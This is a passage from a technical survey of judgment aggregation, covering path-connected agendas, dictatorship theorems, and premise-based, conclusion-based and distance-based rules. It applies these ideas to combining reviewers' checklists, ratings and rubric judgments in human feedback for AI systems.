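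A group with an odd number of members can handle this agenda by accepting a statement when an odd number of them accept it. For example, three people with the rows 111, 100 and 010 produce 001, which is feasible. The rule satisfies unanimity and systematicity and has no dictator. But a statement that passes with one supporter fails with two. Few groups would want such a rule, and Szegedy and Xu report that Dokow and Holzman questioned whether agendas of this kind count as escapes from impossibility. Monotonicity, the condition that extra support never turns a group against a statement, excludes the rule.

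Arrow's agenda differs from the doctrinal one in being path-connected. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every statement to every other. One statement conditionally entails another if accepting it together with certain further statements forces acceptance of the other. Those further statements must be compatible both with the first statement and with the negation of the second.

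In Arrow's agenda, such a chain leads from a≻b to its opposite:

- a≻b forces a≻c, given b≻c.
- a≻c forces b≻c, given b≻a.
- b≻c forces b≻a, given c≻a.

The chain allows a coalition that wins one comparison to win the others. It does not make a≻b contradictory, because the assumptions change from step to step. In the doctrinal agenda, accepting p can force a group to accept "p and q", and rejecting p forces it to reject "p and q", but rejecting a statement never forces it to accept another. The group can therefore safely reject every statement that lacks unanimous support.

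The same escape works for the climate committee's agenda of p, "p → q" and q if the group reverses the rule for two of the statements, accepting p only if everyone does but accepting "p → q" or q if anyone does. The committee's rows 111, 100 and 010 then give 011, which is coherent. Grossi and Pigozzi also show that the contract case's agenda becomes path-connected if it includes the legal doctrine that liability requires both a contract and a breach. A judge may then reject the doctrine. If the group rejects p, q, liability and the doctrine, it contradicts itself, because rejecting the first three is consistent with the doctrine. The court's escape therefore depends on not putting the doctrine to a vote.

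Grossi and Pigozzi list four combinations of agenda properties and conditions that force a dictatorship. In each, the rule must accept every profile and return complete and consistent verdicts. The last two columns show whether each theorem applies to the doctrinal agenda and to Arrow's.

| Agenda | Conditions on the rule | Doctrinal agenda | Arrow's agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-simple, evenly negatable | Unanimity, systematicity | yes | yes |
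| Non-simple | Systematicity, monotonicity | yes | yes |
| Path-connected, evenly negatable | Unanimity, independence | no | yes |
| Path-connected | Unanimity, independence, monotonicity | no | yes |

Dietrich and List proved the first result, and both they and Dokow and Holzman proved the third. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proved the two that use monotonicity. A path-connected agenda is always non-simple, so listing both properties in the table would be redundant. For the last three combinations, the converse also holds. If the agenda lacks the stated properties, some non-dictatorial rule satisfies the conditions for a suitable number of people.

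Szegedy and Xu state the two results about independence in terms of feasible rows, so the results also apply to binary aggregation. They also find that if a set of rows is not path-connected, then for each issue, either every rule that satisfies unanimity and independence copies one person's answer on that issue, or some such rule decides it in one of three ways. The rule can combine two people's answers with "and" or "or", take the majority of three people's answers, or check whether the number of yeses among three people is odd. The escapes described above are examples of these methods.

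### A test on statements about necessity

Nagai and Ono ask whether dictatorship still follows if people vote only on modal statements, such as the statement that something must be true. They build their agenda from a single statement p by repeatedly applying the operator "necessarily". In the simplest case, possible worlds form a ring, and each statement on the agenda means that p is true throughout a particular block of worlds. Applying the operator again moves the block around the ring.

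Logical connections arise where blocks overlap. For example, with ten worlds numbered 0 to 9 and blocks of four, if p is true in worlds 9, 0, 1 and 2, and also in worlds 2, 3, 4 and 5, then it is true in worlds 0, 1, 2 and 3. Accepting the first two statements forces the third, much as accepting p and q forces "p and q". Nagai and Ono prove that, given such overlaps, every rule that satisfies unanimity and what they call positive-negative neutrality is a dictatorship. Positive-negative neutrality requires the group's verdict to reverse if the people who accept a statement in one profile are exactly those who reject it in another.

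They show that positive-negative neutrality implies independence but is stronger, and the theorem needs the stronger condition. Each person's verdicts correspond to the set of worlds where, in her view, p is true. Suppose the group takes p to be true only in the worlds that belong to everyone's set. It then accepts a statement about a block exactly when everyone accepts it, and its verdicts are always consistent. The rule of unanimity or rejection therefore works here, as it does for the doctrinal agenda. Independence and unanimity alone do not force a dictatorship on this agenda, although the title calls the result "Arrow-type".

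### Incomplete verdicts and infinite groups

All four theorems in the table require the group to accept or reject every statement. Grossi and Pigozzi also describe a result for groups that may leave some questions open, as long as their verdicts are consistent and include all their consequences on the agenda. On a non-simple, evenly negatable agenda, unanimity and systematicity then allow only oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly what every member of a fixed subgroup accepts. The subgroup can be the whole group, in which case all three comparisons in Condorcet's example would be left open. The group would avoid the cycle but have no ranking.

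The step from winning coalitions to a dictator also requires a finite number of people. With infinitely many people, a group could accept a statement whenever all but finitely many of them accept it. This rule has no dictator and is always consistent, but it does not settle a question when infinitely many people are on each side. Grossi and Pigozzi use a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski to show that the rule can be extended to answer every question and still have no dictator. The result holds for every agenda, including Arrow's, and could matter for a decision that counts all future generations as voters. Tarski's theorem proves that such a rule exists but does not provide a procedure for applying it.

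## Combining checklists, ratings and rankings from several people

No rule meets every condition when the questions are closely linked, so people who evaluate something together have to decide which condition to give up. Suppose three reviewers each judge whether a chatbot's answer is accurate and whether it is harmless, and they have agreed that "acceptable" means both. Their judgments match those of the three judges in the contract case.

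| | accurate | harmless | acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reviewer 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority on every column | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority on the criteria only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority on the verdict only | – | – | 0 |

### What each rule gives up

Majority voting on every column gives up feasibility. The group calls the answer accurate and harmless but not acceptable, which contradicts its own definition.

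A premise-based rule takes majorities on the criteria and derives the verdict from them. Here it accepts the answer, although two of the three reviewers would reject it. It can even overrule a unanimous verdict. Suppose an acceptable answer must meet three criteria, and the reviewers mark them 110, 101 and 011. Every reviewer rejects the answer, but the rule accepts it because each criterion has a majority. Grandi uses the same three rows to illustrate the "multiple election paradox", in which voting issue by issue produces a combination that nobody voted for. Reviewers can also gain by misreporting. In the original example, Reviewer 2 can get the answer rejected by calling it inaccurate as well as harmful.

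A conclusion-based rule takes a majority vote on the verdict alone, so it rejects the answer. Its verdict never goes against most reviewers, but it comes without reasons, so the chatbot's developer would not learn whether to work on accuracy or safety.

A distance-based rule picks the feasible row that differs from the reviewers' rows in the fewest places overall. The row 111 differs from 100 in two places and from 010 in two, for a total of 4. The rows 100 and 010 also total 4, and 000 totals 5. Three rows therefore tie, and the answer is accepted in one and rejected in the other two. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe the same case in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, with "safe", "helpful" and "should be given" as the three columns, and mention choosing the closest consistent result as a common remedy. In their example, that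 remedy needs a tie-break to decide whether the answer should be given.

Larger panels can avoid the tie. When the majority row is 110, changing any one answer makes the row feasible, so the closest row is the one with the narrowest majority reversed. The table shows two panels of seven.

| | Reviewers with 111 | With 100 | With 010 | Closest row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 111 |
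| Panel B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 100 |

Panel A votes 5–2 that the answer is accurate, 5–2 that it is harmless and 4–3 that it is not acceptable. The vote on acceptability is the narrowest, so the rule reverses it and accepts the answer. In Panel B the narrowest vote is 4–3 that the answer is harmless, so the rule reverses that vote and rejects the answer. The premise-based rule accepts the answer in both panels, and the conclusion-based rule rejects it in both.

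The closest-row rule violates independence. If the two reviewers with 010 in Panel A had submitted 100 instead, the same three people would call the answer acceptable, but the group's verdict would change from yes to no. The premise-based rule violates independence in the same way.

On Condorcet's profile, the closest-row rule again gives a three-way tie at 4. Each voter's ranking disagrees with each of the other two on two pairs of alternatives, and the three rankings that nobody submitted each have a total of 5. For rankings, the rule is known as the Kemeny rule.

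### When majority voting is safe

Sometimes a group need not give up anything, because its constraint passes Grandi and Endriss's test: no clause, or either/or requirement, has to link more than two answers. The reviewers' definition of "acceptable" amounts to three clauses:

- The answer is not acceptable, or it is accurate.
- The answer is not acceptable, or it is harmless.
- The answer is not accurate, or it is not harmless, or it is acceptable.

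The checklist fails the test because its third clause links three answers and no shorter clause can replace it. Condorcet's problem fails too, because of transitivity.

Grandi proves that every such failure leads to a paradox. If a forbidden combination of three or more answers becomes permissible when any one answer is left open, three people can each depart from it on a different answer and still submit a feasible row. Each answer in the forbidden combination then has at least two supporters out of three. For the combination 110, this produces the reviewers' rows, 010, 100 and 111.

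Rules with a pass mark also fail the test. Suppose an answer passes if it meets at least two of three criteria. Three reviewers each find a different single criterion met and fail the answer, while two others find all three met and pass it. Majority voting on each question then finds that the answer meets all three criteria but fails. Grandi gives this profile as a strict version of the Ostrogorski paradox, which concerns voters who choose the party they agree with on the most issues.

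### What people may submit and what the group may decide

So far the same constraint has applied to the reviewers and to the group. Endriss (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints*, uses a separate constraint for each. A rationality constraint limits what individuals may submit, and a feasibility constraint limits what the group may decide. In his example, five councillors vote on three projects. Each councillor must support at least one project, but the town cannot afford all three. Their rows are 110, 001, 101, 110 and 111, so every project has a majority and the result is over budget. The affordable rows closest to the five councillors' rows overall are 110 and 101. Endriss suggests that the council might prefer 101, because 110 would fund both projects that the second councillor rejected and not the one she supported.

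Endriss also extends the two-answer test. Majority voting always gives a feasible result exactly when two conditions hold. First, every row that individuals may submit must be feasible for the group, since everyone might submit the same row. Second, every irreducible clause of three or more answers in the group's constraint must follow from a clause of at most two answers in the individuals' constraint.

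This suggests that the reviewers could also keep the full definition for themselves but require only that any answer the group accepts be accurate and harmless. Each of these two requirements links only two judgments, so majority voting is safe and 110 is a permissible result. The group then no longer promises to accept every answer that meets both criteria.

For rankings, the group's constraint can decide who wins. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters.

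| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Majorities put A above B (12–11), B above C (13–10) and C above A (15–8), which is a cycle. If the group must produce a full ranking, the closest one is B, C, A, which reverses only the narrowest majority. Endriss proves that the closest-row rule becomes the Borda rule if the group only has to name a winner and tie the rest. The Borda rule gives an alternative one point each time a voter ranks it above another, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.

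### Ratings

Numerical ratings can conflict in the same way. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who estimate output per worker, the number of workers and GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent, but multiplying the median estimates of output per worker and the number of workers gives a GDP of €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Using averages also produces two different GDP figures, €3,090 billion and about €3,016 billion.

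Whether a scorecard has this problem depends on how it calculates the overall score. Suppose three reviewers rate accuracy and harmlessness at 5 and 1, 1 and 5, and 4 and 4. If the overall score is the sum, averaging avoids the problem because the average of the sums equals the sum of the averages. Taking medians doesn't avoid it, since the median for each criterion is 4, which gives a total of 8, but the median of the reviewers' totals is 6. If the overall score is the lower of the two ratings, both averages and medians have the problem.

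Medians also require only that ratings can be ordered, whereas Dietrich and List point out that an average means little if the choice of scale is arbitrary. Medians are harder to manipulate, too. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two evaluators rate a response 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3. By reporting 0, the third lowers the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6.

Turning degrees of confidence into yes/no judgments creates a further difficulty. Ivanovska and Slavkovik (2019), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments*, consider a traveller who wants a yes or no on a hotel from sources that report only likelihoods. In their model, the sources obey the laws of probability, while the final judgments obey the traveller's own definitions. Accepting whatever passes a threshold is one way to reach those judgments, but it can produce a contradiction even with one reviewer.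 Someone may consistently think an answer is 60% likely to be accurate, 60% likely to be harmless and 40% likely to be both. A threshold just above one half would then give yes to "accurate", yes to "harmless" and no to "both" (110).

### Facts or tastes

Kornhauser and Sager's objection that judgments, unlike preferences, can be wrong still applies when both are put in the same format. A reviewer who enters a 1 under "harmless" may be recording a finding about likely harm or expressing their own tolerance for risk, and the choice of rule depends on which.

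If the reviewers are judging matters of fact, a good rule tends to give the correct verdict. Suppose each of three reviewers is right about each criterion 80% of the time, independently, and derives a verdict from those judgments. If the answer is accurate and harmless, the premise-based rule accepts it about 80% of the time and the conclusion-based rule about 70%. If it is accurate but harmful, the premise-based rule correctly rejects it about 91% of the time and the conclusion-based rule about 93%. Which rule is better depends on how common good answers are and which mistake is worse. Slavkovik notes that much of the legal literature on the paradox is about when a court should vote on reasons and when on verdicts.

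If the reviewers report tastes, there is no correct verdict, so the premise-based rule loses its advantage in accuracy, and it matters more that two of three people do not want the answer. Many checklists mix facts with tastes or values, since accuracy is usually a matter of fact and harmlessness is partly a matter of values. Dietrich and List allow for rules that treat different issues differently, but such a rule must still produce a coherent row.

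In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) predicted people's overall choices between two responses from scores on separate criteria, naming a winner only when one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The prediction contradicted a rater's choice in 0.6% of cases when it used that rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average of other raters' scores. In these cases, people differed far more over how the responses scored on the criteria than over how those scores led to a verdict, but the figures cannot show whether they differed over facts or tastes.

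### Human feedback for AI systems

Grossi's 2008 and 2009 papers do not discuss human feedback for AI systems. Applying his translation to it is an inference from the problems' shared structure.

Recent work on such feedback mostly concerns preferences. Developers often ask people which of two responses they prefer, then train a reward model to score responses in a way that predicts those choices. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats this as preference aggregation and shows that standard statistical models for it fail basic axioms. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. It explains that, with complete data and no limits on the scores, the usual training method ranks responses by the Borda rule. It also observes that this method treats conflicting preferences as noisy reports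 of a common truth, and so as matters of fact rather than taste. The survey covers cycles among responses but not logically linked verdicts. The example from Conitzer and colleagues does concern linked verdicts, but it is a short illustration in their closing statement, not a study of real feedback.

Rubrics come closer to judgment aggregation because they consist of yes/no questions. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), AI judges that use rubrics check each criterion separately and typically add up the results with equal weights. The total cannot show whether the answers contradict each other. For example, if "acceptable" were a third criterion beside "accurate" and "harmless", the infeasible row 110 (accurate and harmless but not acceptable) would score two out of three.

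Pan and colleagues study a different gap, in rubrics that list criteria but do not say how to weigh them against each other. They gave AI judges pairs of responses with exact results on five criteria. They told the judges to name no winner if each response was ahead on at least one criterion, and not to go by the majority of criteria. Six models with no reasoning step still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same response after the order was swapped, it chose the one that was ahead on more criteria. Models with reasoning enabled broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments, but following a rule well does not supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. The three reviewers have the opposite problem, because their definition settles the verdict for each of them and the contradiction appears only when they combine their answers.
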